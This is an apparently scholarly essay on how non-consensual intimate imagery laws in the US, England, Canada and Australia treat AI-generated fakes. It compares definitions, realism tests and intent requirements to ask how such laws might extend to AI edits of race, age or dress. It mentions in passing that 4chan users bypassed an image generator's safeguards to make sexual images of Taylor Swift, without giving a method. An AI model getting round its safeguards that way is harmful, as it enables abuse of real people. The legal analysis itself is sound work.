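# Lessons from Non-Consensual Intimate Imagery Laws for Regulating AI Alterations of Real People

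## What the laws cover and what an identity-altering output is

Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means nude or sexual images of an identifiable person that someone makes or shares without that person's consent. The images may be real photographs or ones generated or altered with software. In the 2000s, a few legislatures made it a crime to share such images. Many more did so after 2013, and most recent laws also cover images made with AI. An identity-altering output is an AI-made image, video or voice that changes how a real, identifiable person appears or sounds. This category is broader than NCII and includes fake nudes, a portrait that gives a white man dark skin, and a video of a mayor giving a speech she never gave.

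### From "revenge porn" to synthetic images

The early statutes were written for cases in which a former partner shared a real photograph. Citron and Franks (2014) open *Criminalizing Revenge Porn* with a woman they call Jane, who let her boyfriend photograph her naked because he assured her that only he would see the picture. After they separated, he posted it on a "revenge porn" site with her contact details, and strangers began to write and phone her, many of them wanting sex. Police officers told her they could do nothing, because her state's harassment law required a course of conduct and he had posted only once. He might have faced prosecution if he had taken the photograph secretly. In 2014, a New York court dismissed a harassment charge against a man who had put his ex-girlfriend's nude photographs on Twitter and sent them to her employer and her sister, because he had not sent them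 to her.

New Jersey already had a law that fitted Jane's case. Since January 2004, disclosing an image of someone's exposed intimate parts without consent had been a crime there, punishable by three to five years in prison, though prosecutors had used the law only a few times by 2014. California's law of October 2013 was much narrower. It applied only if the offender had taken the picture himself on the understanding that it would stay private, and had both intended and caused serious emotional distress. It did not cover a man who passed on a selfie that his girlfriend had sent him. Six states had such laws when Citron and Franks wrote. Forty-eight state legislatures had passed one by October 2021, according to *Drafting an Effective "Revenge Porn" Law* (Franks, 2021), a guide for legislators from the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, the US campaign group Franks then led.

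England and Wales followed in 2015 by making it an offence to share a private sexual image with intent to distress the person in it. Police had recorded at least 28,201 reports of such sharing by the end of 2021, according to *Intimate Image Abuse* (2022), a review by the Law Commission, the independent body that recommends law reform to the government.

These laws assumed that a camera had recorded the image. In 2017 a Reddit user put celebrities' faces on the bodies in existing explicit videos with publicly available AI software, and called the result a "deepfake". Mohlin (2025), in *Synthetic Images, Authentic Harms*, describes how more than a dozen women in New York found fake explicit videos of themselves between 2019 and 2021. A former classmate, Patrick Carey, had taken their photographs from social media, put their faces into pornography and posted the videos with their names, addresses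 and phone numbers. New York had no statute against manipulated explicit images of adults. Prosecutors could charge him only because they found one video of an underage victim, which fell under the law on child sexual abuse material. England had a similar gap, because the 2015 offence did not cover images that someone had altered to make them sexual. Allen (2022), in *Deepfake porn and the Law Commission's final report on intimate image abuse*, listed this abuse among those that went unpunished.

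Legislators have mostly closed that gap. Mohlin lists twenty-two US states that criminalise synthetic intimate images, and does not claim the list is complete. The federal law grew out of a school case. In October 2023, classmates ran two high school girls' public photographs through "nudify" tools, and the girls' families asked Congress to act. Miers (2025), *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, recounts the case but attacks the resulting law as censorship. The U.S. Congress's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) covers both real images and "digital forgeries". The UK Parliament's *Online Safety Act 2023* extended the sharing offence to any photograph or film that "shows, or appears to show" a person in an intimate state. Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* then made it an offence to create such a fake or ask for one. According to the law firm Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026),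 the government brought that offence into force in February 2026, after an outcry over sexualised edits by Grok, the AI tool on the platform X.

The name changed from "revenge porn" because that term described the wrong badly. Revenge is only one of many motives. Franks cites a survey in which nearly 80% of perpetrators reported some reason other than a wish to hurt the victim. Perpetrators have reason to play down malice, so it is probably more common than their answers suggest, but some cases involve no revenge at all. Site owners post images for money, and nursing home workers have posted images of naked patients for entertainment. McGlynn and Rackley (2017), in *Image-Based Sexual Abuse*, also object to the word "porn". They argue that it suggests choice and legitimacy, and that it led some legislatures to ask whether the image was pornographic or whether the sharer wanted sexual gratification.

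Labels of this kind can become things a prosecutor has to prove. The Law Commission found that under the 2015 offence, someone who admitted sharing an image without consent could still avoid conviction if prosecutors could not prove an intent to cause distress. Many people in Britain use McGlynn and Rackley's term, "image-based sexual abuse". "Non-consensual intimate imagery" is plainer and puts the missing consent first.

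The laws address the harm of losing control over one's own body and image. Citron and Franks cite a survey of 1,244 people in which more than half of the victims said their naked photographs had appeared next to their full name and social network profile, and a study in which over 80% of victims suffered severe distress and anxiety. Schools have dismissed teachers whose pictures appeared online. A synthetic image reveals no secret, because the body shown is not the victim's. McGlynn, in a November 2024 briefing for a bill in the House of Lords, argues that the victim still loses control, because the maker decides how the woman appears, talks and acts. One victim described looking at the treasured photograph that someone had used and seeing "the picture of an assault".

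The point about control does not depend on nudity. A man whose voice is cloned to make a racist speech has also lost control of how he appears and talks. The main dispute over extending these laws is whether that loss is serious enough to be a crime without the sexual violation.

### The parts of an offence

Franks reduces the offence to disclosing a private, sexually explicit image of an identifiable person without that person's consent. A working statute adds a fault element (the state of mind the prosecution must prove) and exceptions. Newer laws also specify who must remove the image and who enforces that duty. In the United States, the Take It Down Act would apply if Jane's former boyfriend posted her photograph today.

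The image qualifies because it shows her naked and her name appears beside it. Her face need not be visible, because a birthmark or another recognisable feature is enough. Congress made it a crime to "knowingly publish" the image through an online service, which plainly covers a post on a public website. A message to one friend might not count, because Congress did not define "publish", as the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) points out.

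When the photograph is real, consent matters indirectly. Prosecutors must show that he obtained or created it in circumstances where he knew, or should have known, that she could reasonably expect privacy. His promise to her meets that requirement. He cannot defend himself by saying that she posed willingly or let him keep a copy, because under the Act neither fact establishes consent to publication. Police took the opposite view with Holly Jacobs, another woman in Citron and Franks's article, telling her that her ex owned the pictures she had given him and could share them freely.

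He must have published knowingly, and he must have either intended or caused harm. Even if he says it was a joke, the harm counts against him, since Jane stayed away from work for days. An English prosecutor would have less to prove. The base offence in the 2023 Act requires no proof of motive, only that he shared intentionally, without consent and without a reasonable belief in consent. Proof that he meant to distress her, or acted for sexual gratification, raises the maximum sentence to two years.

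The exceptions protect people who handle the image for good reasons, so Jane can send the post to the police and her lawyer can file it in court. The federal offence also excludes anything she had voluntarily exposed in a public or commercial setting, and anything of public concern.

Federal prosecutors can charge the ex-boyfriend, who faces up to two years in prison. The website must take the picture down within 48 hours of a valid request from Jane, and the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforces this requirement. Jane can also sue the ex-boyfriend under a 2022 federal law.

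The law applies differently if Jane never posed and he instead ran a holiday snapshot of her through a nudification tool, which is software that turns a photograph of a clothed person into a realistic nude. If a reasonable viewer could not tell the result from a real photograph, it is a digital forgery, and prosecutors must show that he published it without her consent. Her right to sue becomes uncertain, since Congress did not mention altered images in the 2022 law. If he keeps the picture on his phone and threatens nobody, he has not broken the federal Act, but in England he has committed an offence by making it. McGlynn lists Victoria in Australia, Texas, South Korea and the Netherlands as places that had criminalised creating such images by late 2024.

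### The kinds of identity-altering output

Fake nudes are only part of what these tools can do to a likeness. The main kinds are:

- Undressing, where a tool takes one clothed photograph and returns a nude or sexual image of the same person.
- Sexual face swaps, where a tool puts a real person's face on someone else's body in an existing sexual picture or video. The owner of the body may be a victim too: McGlynn reports deepfakes built on footage from a sex-trafficking case.
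- Changes of dress. A suit becomes a swimsuit, a headscarf disappears, a prison uniform appears.
- Changes of race, age, weight, gender or disability, such as lighter skin, forty extra years, a heavier body, or a wheelchair that the person does not use.
- Invented speech or conduct, such as a cloned voice reading words its owner never spoke, or a video of a man throwing a punch that he never threw.

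Intimate-image laws cover edits that undress a person and sexual face swaps, but only some changes of dress. English law generally covers an edit that leaves a woman in her underwear, but not one that removes her headscarf. The English creation offence also excludes changing only the sitter's skin colour in a real nude photograph, because the edit adds nothing intimate.

Legislators addressed sexual fakes first because those were the fakes they saw. Mohlin cites a 2023 count in which 98% of deepfake videos online were explicit, and McGlynn reports that 99% of those explicit videos showed women. The count covers only videos, so it does not show how often people's age or race is now altered in still photographs, which takes far less work than faking a video.

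### How an image editor changes a likeness

An AI image editor takes a photograph and a written instruction and returns a new picture. Many editors use diffusion models, which Mohlin places at the forefront of the technology. Developers build a diffusion model by adding random noise to a very large collection of captioned pictures and training a neural network to remove it. The trained network can then turn pure noise into a new picture, step by step.

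To edit a photograph, the software uses it as a guide alongside the user's instruction. It converts the photograph into numbers that record its shapes, colours and facial features, and also converts the instruction, such as "make him eighty years old", into numbers. The network starts with noise, or with the photograph partly obscured by noise, and removes the noise a little at a time. At each step, the photograph's numbers steer the result towards the same face, pose and background, while the instruction's numbers steer it towards wrinkles and white hair. Some editors also let the user mark the area to repaint and leave the rest unchanged.

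If a user asks the network to remove a woman's dress, it has no data about the body underneath, so it fills the space with a plausible body based on patterns in its training pictures. It generates the old man's wrinkles the same way. A general-purpose editor can in principle make either change, and the difference between a harmless picture and an abusive one may be a few words of instruction, unless the developer has blocked them.

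The finished picture also carries no sign that the person in it agreed. Jane's photograph was identical, pixel for pixel, on her boyfriend's phone and on the website. A portrait that ages an actor by forty years could have been commissioned by a film studio or made by a stalker, and the file could be the same either way. Intimate images are worth comparing with other alterations of real people because they share this difficulty, and legislators have already tried several answers to it for intimate images. When English courts judge whether a sharer reasonably believed in consent, they look at any steps he took to find out. Franks's model law punishes a sharer who consciously disregards the risk that the person has not agreed. The Take It Down Act requires the victim to act first, by stating in her removal request a good-faith belief that the image is not consensual.

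Any of these answers could apply to an edit of someone's race or weight. The starting presumption of non-consent would be harder to carry over. A moderator who assumes that a stranger's nude was posted without permission will often be right, at least outside commercial pornography, but the same assumption about every edit that adds a costume or ages a face would probably be wrong most of the time.

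### Main laws by date

- January 2004, New Jersey: the first US state crime of disclosing intimate images without consent takes effect.
- October 2013, California: a narrow offence for photographers who share private images to cause distress.
- April 2015, England and Wales: the Criminal Justice and Courts Act 2015 bans sharing private sexual images with intent to distress.
- 2022, United States: Congress gives victims a federal right to sue.
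- 31 January 2024, England and Wales: the Online Safety Act 2023 offences begin, covering real and apparent images.
- 19 May 2025, United States: the Take It Down Act becomes law, with platforms' removal duties due a year later.
- 6 February 2026, England and Wales: creating or requesting a synthetic intimate image of an adult becomes an offence.
- 29 April 2026, United Kingdom: the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, with an offence of making or supplying nudification tools, receives Royal Assent.

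## Which images count as intimate

Before considering consent or motive, a court must decide whether the law covers the kind of picture at issue. Legislators set three thresholds. The picture must show enough of the body or something sexual enough, it must look real enough if it is synthetic, and the person in it must be identifiable. A picture that misses any of these falls outside the statute, although harassment or defamation law may still apply.

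### How much of the body

The U.S. Take It Down Act reuses the definition of an intimate image from the 2022 law that lets victims sue, the U.S. Code's *Civil action relating to disclosure of intimate images*. An image is intimate if it shows a person's uncovered genitals, pubic area or anus, an uncovered "post-pubescent female nipple", sexual fluids on or coming from someone's body, or someone engaging in sexually explicit conduct. The definition does not mention buttocks or underwear.

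The list contains a drafting error. Congress put explicit conduct under the heading of sexual fluids, so read literally, the list covers a couple having sex only as a "display or transfer" of fluids. The editors of the Code marked the passage "So in original". The U.S. Congress's *DEFIANCE Act of 2025* (2025), a bill that the Senate passed in January 2026, lists explicit conduct separately.

The English definition is longer. Parliament added it to the *Sexual Offences Act 2003* (2003) twenty years after passing that Act, and it uses the phrase "intimate state". A person is in an intimate state if the image shows them in a sexual act, doing something that a reasonable person would consider sexual, with exposed genitals, buttocks or breasts, urinating or defecating, or cleaning themselves afterwards. Body parts count as exposed if they are visible through wet or transparent clothing or covered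 only by underwear. They also count if they are hidden by a hand, an object or a digital edit such as a black bar, as long as the hidden area is about the size of underwear or smaller. The definition excludes anything "of a kind ordinarily seen in public", except breastfeeding.

Suppose someone edits a photograph of a clothed woman, and the result passes for a real photograph of her. The two definitions give different answers depending on what the new picture shows:

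| The edited picture shows her | Take It Down Act | English "intimate state" |
|---|---|---|
| with bare breasts | Yes | Yes |
| from behind, with bare buttocks | No | Yes |
| in underwear | No | Usually |
| in a wet blouse, breasts visible through it | Unclear, since the nipple must be "uncovered" | Yes |
| naked, with small black bars over breasts and groin | Probably not | Yes |
| using the toilet, with no body part showing | No | Yes |
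| in a bikini on a beach | No | Probably not |
| without the headscarf she always wears | No | No |

Bikini images are hard to classify under English law. Fedorczyk, who works on AI ethics at Oxford, described how Grok users could upload a picture and have the person's clothes removed, leaving them in underwear, bikinis, transparent attire or sexualised poses. The English definition explicitly includes underwear and transparent clothing, and it covers a pose if a reasonable person would consider the conduct sexual. A bikini is not underwear, and people ordinarily wear one in public. Mills & Reeve, a British law firm, concluded that many of the troubling Grok images met the definition. It seems right that the firm did not say all, because a user can take an image outside the definition by typing "bikini" instead of "underwear". The woman in the picture may see little difference between the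 two.

Bikini images might have counted as intimate under the exception the Law Commission recommended, which was for things ordinarily seen "on a public street", where bikinis are rare. Parliament's exception is for things ordinarily seen "in public", which includes beaches and swimming pools.

American states also define nudity differently. *Let's Be Realistic* (Saenz, 2024) compares state laws on sexual deepfakes and finds that several limit nudity to exposed genitals, pubic area, buttocks or female breasts. Hawaii's definition also includes sheer clothing that exposes those areas. Saenz wants Congress to adopt Hawaii's definition because a fake can humiliate a woman without showing her fully naked.

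The usual objection to a broad definition is that it would criminalize parents who post a picture of their baby in the bath, a danger Franks raised in her guide for legislators. Saenz replies that this danger disappears with deepfakes, since nobody makes one innocently. That argument is persuasive for fake nudes but much weaker for edits of dress, age or weight, which people often make innocently.

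### From real photographs to fakes

The first definitions had no realism threshold because their drafters had real photographs in mind. England's 2015 offence went further and shut most fakes out expressly. The *Criminal Justice and Courts Act 2015 Explanatory Notes* (2015) set out three situations in which an altered or combined picture did not count as private and sexual:

- No part of it came from a picture that was already private and sexual.
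- It was private or sexual only because of the alteration.
- The victim appeared with the sexual material only because of the alteration.

A nudified holiday photo failed on the second ground, and a face swapped into a pornographic film failed on the third. An altered picture could still count if the victim had posed for a private, sexual original that someone later cropped or brightened.

In 1994 Parliament extended the law on indecent photographs of children to "pseudo-photographs", images that appear to be photographs, whether made with computer graphics or in another way, but it did not do the same for adults. McGlynn and her colleagues identified this gap in 2017, when they called the practice "sexualised photoshopping". In 2019 they worked with politicians and policy-makers to propose amendments to a bill on upskirting, the taking of pictures up someone's clothes. Parliament closed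 the gap for sharing in the 2023 Act, though the definition used before that Act still matters for older conduct. The Revenge Porn Helpline, in *Are my images intimate?*, tells victims that whether an image counts as intimate depends on when the crime happened and where in the UK they live.

Canada's statutes went through three wordings. The Criminal Code, as it stood in 2024, defined an intimate image as "a visual recording of a person made by any means". It also required the person to have had a reasonable expectation of privacy both when the recording was made and when the offender distributed it. The privacy condition makes little sense for a fake, because if nobody ever recorded the person naked, there was no such recording during which they could have expected privacy.

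British Columbia, New Brunswick, Prince Edward Island and Saskatchewan then widened their civil laws, under which victims can sue, to include images altered to show a person nude or in a sexual act. The new definitions plainly cover face swaps and nudified snapshots. The legal scholars Laidlaw and Young and the Uniform Law Conference of Canada, which drafts model statutes, had recommended broader definitions.

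It covers fully generated images less clearly. In January 2024, users of the message board 4chan bypassed the safeguards on an AI image generator and made sexual pictures of the singer Taylor Swift, which spread on X. They may not have altered any particular photograph. Her lawyers could argue that the generator had learned her face from photographs, so each output is an altered version of them. A defendant could reply that nobody can produce an original photograph that was altered.

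Manitoba's 2024 amendment avoids this argument. It covers a recording that "in a reasonably convincing manner, falsely depicts an identifiable person" as nude or in explicit sexual activity, regardless of how the maker produced it. For fakes, Manitoba also replaced the expectation of privacy requirement with a requirement that it be reasonable to suspect that the person would not consent.

In the United States, the Take It Down Act has not settled whether victims of fakes can sue under the 2022 law. The National Association of Attorneys General, in *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery*, explains how lawyers could use the Act to argue either side. Congress created separate offences for real images and forgeries and left the 2022 law unchanged, which may mean that only victims of real images can sue under it. But Congress also defined a digital forgery as "any intimate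 visual depiction" created with software, and if a forgery is a kind of intimate visual depiction, the 2022 law already covers it.

### How realistic the image must be

Drafters who include fakes in a definition have to specify how realistic a fake must be. Congress chose a demanding test, under which a picture is a digital forgery only if a reasonable person, viewing it "as a whole", could not distinguish it from an authentic picture of the individual. South Dakota similarly requires that a reasonable person would mistakenly believe the picture to be real. Manitoba requires only that the fake be reasonably convincing.

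English law uses a different test. The creation offence in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 applies to an image that "appears to be, or to include, a photograph or film of the person", so a picture can qualify by looking like a photograph, even if nobody would believe the event took place. The offence probably covers a photorealistic nude of a cabinet minister standing on the Moon, because it looks like a photograph of her. An American defendant would argue that any reasonable person can distinguish the picture from an authentic one, because she has never been to the Moon. A judge might answer that her face and body look authentic and that the scenery is irrelevant, and the US federal wording allows either reading.

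Drawings and cartoon-style nudes fall outside all of these tests, even when everyone recognises the woman. Legislators have reason to exempt drawings, because a law against rude pictures of real people would also cover satire and a good deal of art. Image tools make the exemption easier to use, because turning a photorealistic nude into an animated one takes only a short prompt. Virginia's law has no such realism test and covers any video or still image "created by any means whatsoever". Saenz recommends similarly broad coverage of material made with technology.

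A label can also take a fake outside the law. If a man posts a convincing fake with the caption "AI-generated", viewers know it is not authentic. Saenz calls South Dakota's wording a large loophole for this reason, and prefers Florida's law, under which a disclaimer that the person did not take part is no defence. In the Take It Down Act, Congress did not specify whether a caption forms part of the picture "as a whole". For its own civil claims, the DEFIANCE Act keeps the indistinguishable test but applies it regardless of any label, accompanying information or setting that implies the picture is fake. The Senate's text also includes a finding that labels do not reduce the harm. *Deepfake Privacy*, a 2021 study by the American researchers Kugler and Pace, found that people thought sharing sexual deepfakes was highly blameworthy even when a label made clear that they were fake.

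Another weakness of the strict test is that it depends on what a reasonable person can spot, and people who see many AI pictures learn the signs, such as skin that is too shiny or a hand with six fingers. A flawed fake may therefore fail the federal test even while the victim's classmates are sharing it. A visible watermark that a tool adds to every picture, for good reasons, might also give people who abuse the tool a defence. Manitoba's "reasonably convincing" looks like the better wording because it leaves more room for small flaws.

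### Who can be recognised

The third threshold is that the image must show an identifiable person. Under the 2022 American law, a person is identifiable by face, likeness or a distinguishing feature such as a birthmark, or from information displayed with the image. A nude with the woman's head cropped out therefore counts if it is posted under her name. For the criminal offence, Congress left out the words about information and required a "face, likeness, or other distinguishing characteristic". A court would probably accept a name as a distinguishing characteristic, but a defendant could cite the omission to argue otherwise.

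Whether an image counts may depend on who must be able to recognise the person in it. Illinois requires that the person be "identifiable to a reasonable person", according to Saenz. If that means a stranger, an image with a blurred face may not qualify, even if the victim's sister would recognise the tattoo and the bedroom wallpaper. Congress did not specify who must recognise the identifying feature. Nor did the English Parliament, which requires only that the image show or appear to show the complainant. Prosecutors in England can presumably prove this with any ordinary evidence, such as the holiday photo that the offender put into the AI tool.

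England's request offence largely avoids the problem, because a person can commit it even if nobody makes the picture. A man who posts a woman's name in a forum and asks for nudes of her has identified her himself, so it doesn't matter whether the result would have looked like her.

Identifiability is harder to establish when an edit changes a person's identity. If someone alters a colleague's race, age and weight in a photograph, each change makes it harder to show that she is the one depicted, and after enough of them a stranger would see a different woman. A rule like the 2022 law's, which lets a name or caption identify the victim, would matter more for such pictures than for a nude with the face intact.

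### Intimacy without nudity

In a few places, intimate image laws already cover more than nudity and sex. English law also covers toileting, one of the four categories the Law Commission recommended, along with sexual, nude and partially nude images. A fake image of a politician on the toilet, with his trousers covering everything, is not sexual, and the US Take It Down Act does not apply to it. It still humiliates him, and making or sharing it without his consent can be an offence in England.

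Under Australia's Online Safety Act 2021, an image can also be intimate if it shows a person without attire of religious or cultural significance that they consistently wear in public because of their background. The image must show them in circumstances where an ordinary reasonable person would expect privacy. A photograph of a Muslim woman at home without her hijab would be one example. The eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, enforces the scheme mainly through removal notices and civil penalties.

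Unlike a list of body parts, this definition requires information that the image may not contain. A moderator who sees a photograph of a woman with uncovered hair cannot tell whether it is intimate, because that depends on how she dresses every day. If she wears a headscarf only on some public occasions, the definition does not cover her.

The privacy condition also works badly for AI edits. The definition includes pictures that only appear to depict someone, so an edit that shows a woman without her headscarf in a bedroom should qualify. An edit that removes the scarf from a photograph of her in a busy street probably would not, because people do not usually expect privacy there. Yet it might hurt her just as much, since it seems to show her choosing to go out uncovered.

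Britain has debated the same step. In 2025 the House of Commons Women and Equalities Committee recommended that the law cover "culturally intimate" images, such as a picture of a Muslim woman without her hijab. In the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, Parliament amended the section that defines an intimate state, but it changed only surrounding rules, such as the meaning of "photograph" and of consent. In 2022 the Law Commission had kept its own list to the four kinds and sought other protection that would depend more on the danger to the woman than on the type of picture. It asked the government to consider whether a further offence was needed for exposing someone to a serious risk of significant harm in an abusive relationship. It also wanted prosecutors' guidance on so-called honour-based abuse to include the intimate image offences.

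The 2026 Act contains a new offence that does not require nudity. Some men ejaculate on photographs of women and post the result online. Parliament made it an offence to share a "semen-defaced image" of another person without consent or a reasonable belief in it. The photograph must show or appear to show the victim, and must have, or appear to have, semen on it or close by. The victim can be fully dressed, as in a staff directory photo. The wrong is in what someone has done to the picture, so this is the clearest English example of a rule against degrading a person's image, though it is limited to sexual degradation and covers sharing but not making. The government had not brought it into force by July 2026.

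Parliament probably wrote this offence with printed photographs and screens in mind, and its wording is harder to apply to AI edits. Dazed, a British magazine, quoted McGlynn saying that Grok users were asking for images that appeared to show semen on women's bodies. In England, the semen must appear to be on or near the photograph. A defendant might argue that an AI edit puts the semen on the woman in the picture, not on the picture itself. Prosecutors have a decent answer, because Parliament defined "photograph" to include computer-altered images, which have no paper surface to stain. American federal law covers these edits more clearly. Congress's list includes sexual fluids on "any part of the body", so a realistic edit that puts semen on a clothed woman's face counts as intimate.

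A clause in the English request offence comes closer to covering changes to race and body than any of these. It makes it an offence to ask for a particular detail to be included in or left out of a synthetic intimate image unless the person depicted consents to that request, and Parliament specified that the detail may relate to the person's appearance. Suppose a woman agrees that her partner may commission a synthetic nude of her, and he asks the maker to give her darker skin or remove a leg. If she has not agreed to that, and he has no good reason to think she has, he has probably committed an offence. The same request for a clothed portrait is lawful because the offence covers only intimate images.

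### Lists and contextual tests

A list of body parts is easier to apply than a test that depends on context. A platform with 48 hours to act on a request can train staff, or software, to look for an uncovered nipple. A teenager can understand the rule before breaking it, which matters when the penalty is prison. But people who want to humiliate someone can stay outside the federal Act's list by showing the person in underwear.

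Contextual tests are harder to evade because they depend on what a reasonable person would think of the whole picture, but their results are harder to predict. Under the 2015 English law, a photograph of someone in underwear was sexual only if the pose or the rest of the picture made it so, and two juries could have disagreed about the same pose. In 2023 Parliament replaced that judgement with a fixed rule on underwear. It kept the reasonable-person test for sexual acts and conduct that are not on the list, and the test of what is "ordinarily seen in public" to exclude harmless pictures. That combination seems sounder than the federal list alone because it gives a clear answer in most cases and leaves only borderline ones, such as bikini pictures, open to argument.

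However, legislators have to keep extending lists of intimate images, and they do so slowly. Parliament needed a separate section for semen-defaced images because a clothed portrait with a stain on it fitted none of the categories it had already named. Legislators could avoid adding more categories by creating a general offence that covers degrading uses of a person's image, but they would then have to define "degrading".

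The choice is harder for edits of race, age, religion or disability. Present laws rely largely on nudity to identify harmful images, because a realistic nude of a named private person is suspicious in itself, whereas darker skin or grey hair is not. A list of forbidden changes would also cover film make-up, family jokes and many phone filters. Some attention to context seems unavoidable, and the Australian provision is one model for limiting it. It names a specific change, requires a fact about the person that others can check, and adds a condition about the setting.

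## Consent, intent and knowledge

If a picture counts as intimate, whether the person who made or posted it committed a crime depends on the fault element, the state of mind that prosecutors must prove. It determines whether the law covers a man who posts a fake nude to punish an ex-partner, and whether it also covers a man who posts the same file because a friend told him, falsely, that the woman is happy for people to see it.

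### What prosecutors may have to prove

Fault elements in these laws concern either the defendant's reason for acting or what he knew and believed about the victim's consent. Roughly from the hardest to prove to the easiest, they are:

| Fault element | Prosecutors must show that he | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intent to cause distress | meant her to suffer | England's 2015 sharing offence |
| Purpose of sexual gratification | acted so that he or someone else could enjoy the image sexually | a more serious English sharing offence of 2023 |
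| Knowledge | knew she had not agreed | Australia's 2024 offence |
| Recklessness | saw a substantial risk that she had not agreed, and took it without justification | Australia's 2024 offence, as an alternative to knowledge |
| No reasonable belief in consent | had no good grounds for thinking she had agreed | England's base offences of sharing and creating |

Lawyers call the motives of causing distress and obtaining gratification forms of specific intent, because prosecutors must prove a purpose beyond the act itself. Sadler's *Unfounded human rights concerns thwart protection from deepfake pornography* compares this requirement with the law on arson. Deliberately setting fire to someone's house is a crime whatever the reason, and prosecutors need evidence about danger to life only for the aggravated offence.

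A base offence does not require a particular motive, but it does not punish accidents. The Law Commission gave the examples of someone who shares an intimate image by mistake and someone who takes a photograph without noticing a nude person in the background. Neither is guilty, because they did not act intentionally.

### England's sharing offences

The 2015 offence of sharing a private sexual image required intent to distress the person in it. The older voyeurism offence covered secretly recording someone for sexual gratification but not to humiliate them. A man who shared his girlfriend's photograph for his friends' sexual pleasure, without wanting to hurt her, committed neither offence. More than 300 respondents to the Law Commission's consultation supported an offence that applied regardless of motive.

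Parliament largely adopted the Commission's design in the Online Safety Act 2023, which replaced the 2015 offence. The base offence of sharing carries up to six months in prison, or up to two years if prosecutors prove one of the two motives. Solicitors Journal's *Insufficient protection for victims of 'deepfake' media* explains that someone convicted of sharing for sexual gratification may also have to register with the police as a sex offender. Threatening to share an intimate image is a separate offence with a maximum sentence of two years. Prosecutors must show that the defendant intended someone to fear that he would carry out the threat, or was reckless about whether they would. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that prosecutors need not prove the image exists.

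The Commission defended the longer sentences as a response to greater blame, not greater harm, because a victim may suffer just as much when the offender meant it as a joke. It compared this structure to the distinction between murder and manslaughter. Prosecutors who cannot prove a motive now lose only the longer sentence instead of the whole case. Parliament kept this structure in 2026, when it replaced the voyeurism and upskirting offences with new ones for taking intimate images, according to the law firm Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026).

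Solicitors Journal would have preferred the distress offence to require proof that the sharing caused the victim distress and that the defendant knew, or ought to have known, that it would. That would cover a man who claims he meant no harm, but the victim would have to show the court how badly he had hurt her. The Commission rejected proof of harm for that reason, and McGlynn and Rackley (2021) agreed in *Policy Briefing on Law Commission Consultation on Intimate Image Abuse*.

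### Making an image and showing nobody

The Commission did not want to criminalise making a fake without sharing it. It thought that most of the harm came from sharing or threats, and that a woman who did not know about a fake suffered little or no harm, so an offence would interfere too much with the maker's freedom of expression. Allen pointed out that the Commission had contradicted itself. It had refused to make harm part of any intimate image offence, which implies that the act itself is the wrong, but then cited a lack of harm as a reason not to criminalise making. She added that files leak, through hacking or otherwise, and that the maker is responsible for that risk.

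In *Creating Sexually Explicit Deepfakes*, McGlynn and Toparlak (2024) compare making a fake with voyeurism, which most countries punish even if the victim never finds out and the voyeur shares nothing. They also answer the objection that a private fake is only a sexual fantasy by pointing out that, unlike a fantasy, a fake is a file that its maker can send to others in seconds.

The comparison with voyeurism is imperfect, because a voyeur sees the victim's real body and the maker of a fake does not. The point about files is stronger, and it fits the law that Parliament eventually passed. A man may still draw his colleague naked in any detail, but he may not make a picture of her that looks like a photograph. If the only wrong were treating her as a sexual object without her consent, the drawing would be just as bad. The photographic fake differs mainly because other people might believe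 it is real.

### The dispute over an intent test for creation

A Conservative government proposed a creation offence in 2024, but its bill lapsed when the general election was called. Labour promised a ban in its manifesto. In December 2024 Baroness Owen, a Conservative peer, brought her own bill to the House of Lords, proposing an offence based on consent alone. It drew support from all parties in the debate, according to Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary proceedings. Peers warned that an intent test would be unenforceable. The justice minister, Lord Ponsonby, promised legislation but would not say whether it would include such a test.

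In January 2025 the government tabled a text under which prosecutors would have had to prove that the maker intended to cause alarm, distress or humiliation, or acted for someone's sexual gratification (UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*). The maximum penalty was a fine. According to Sadler, the Sunday Times reported that ministers thought an offence that didn't require proof of motive would breach Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects freedom of expression.

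Sadler thought this argument very weak. Article 10 allows restrictions that protect other people's reputation and rights, and the European Court of Human Rights gives states wide discretion on sexual morality. The court had upheld the conviction of a Swiss artist for exhibiting paintings of sex between people and animals, even though the paintings raised no question about a real person's consent. The Swiss case makes it hard to argue that Article 10 requires proof of motive, but it doesn't settle the matter because it concerned a public exhibition, not a picture on someone's own computer.

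The government gave way within a week of tabling its text. On 28 January Lord Ponsonby told the Lords that the new offence would require no intent beyond the intent to create the image. Lord Pannick, a barrister, welcomed this, saying that a motive test would let defendants offer "all sorts of spurious explanations" (Parallel Parliament, *Report (2nd Day) (Continued)*, 2025).

Some peers described a consent-based offence as "strict liability", a term for crimes that need no proof of fault on some point. The label is misleading here, because the maker must intend to create the image and lack a reasonable belief in consent. *Deepfake Sextortion in England, Wales and Northern Ireland* (2026), an article on blackmail with fake sexual images, does call for a strict-liability base offence. If that meant removing the defence of reasonable belief, it would punish an artist whose model had forged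 her own consent form.

Three disputes remained after the government dropped the intent test. The outcome of each appears in the Act:

- **Requests.** Baroness Owen wanted an offence of asking someone else to make a fake. She cited a woman called Jodie, whose best friend had posted clothed photographs of her on forums and invited strangers to make pornography from them. Ministers had said they needed more time, because the person who makes the image may live abroad. They gave way on 5 February, and the offence applies wherever in the world the maker is.
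- **Prison.** Lord Ponsonby defended a fine as enough where there was no threat, since prosecutors could bring other charges if there was one. Baroness Owen replied that the image itself threatens a woman whose partner has made it. Courts can now impose up to six months.
- **Reasonable excuse.** The government wanted a defence for exceptional cases, arguing that it could not foresee every situation a new technology would create. Lord Pannick could not think of a case where it should succeed. Parliament kept it, but ministers must review it and report by February 2028, two years after the offences took effect.

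### Harm and recklessness in other countries

Some US states still require a motive. Virginia punishes only people who share or sell intimate images maliciously and with intent to coerce, harass or intimidate. New York requires intent to harm the victim's emotional, financial or physical welfare. It also requires that the defendant knew, or reasonably should have known, that the victim had not consented. A man who sells fake nudes of a colleague could argue in either state that he lacked the required intent because he only wanted money.

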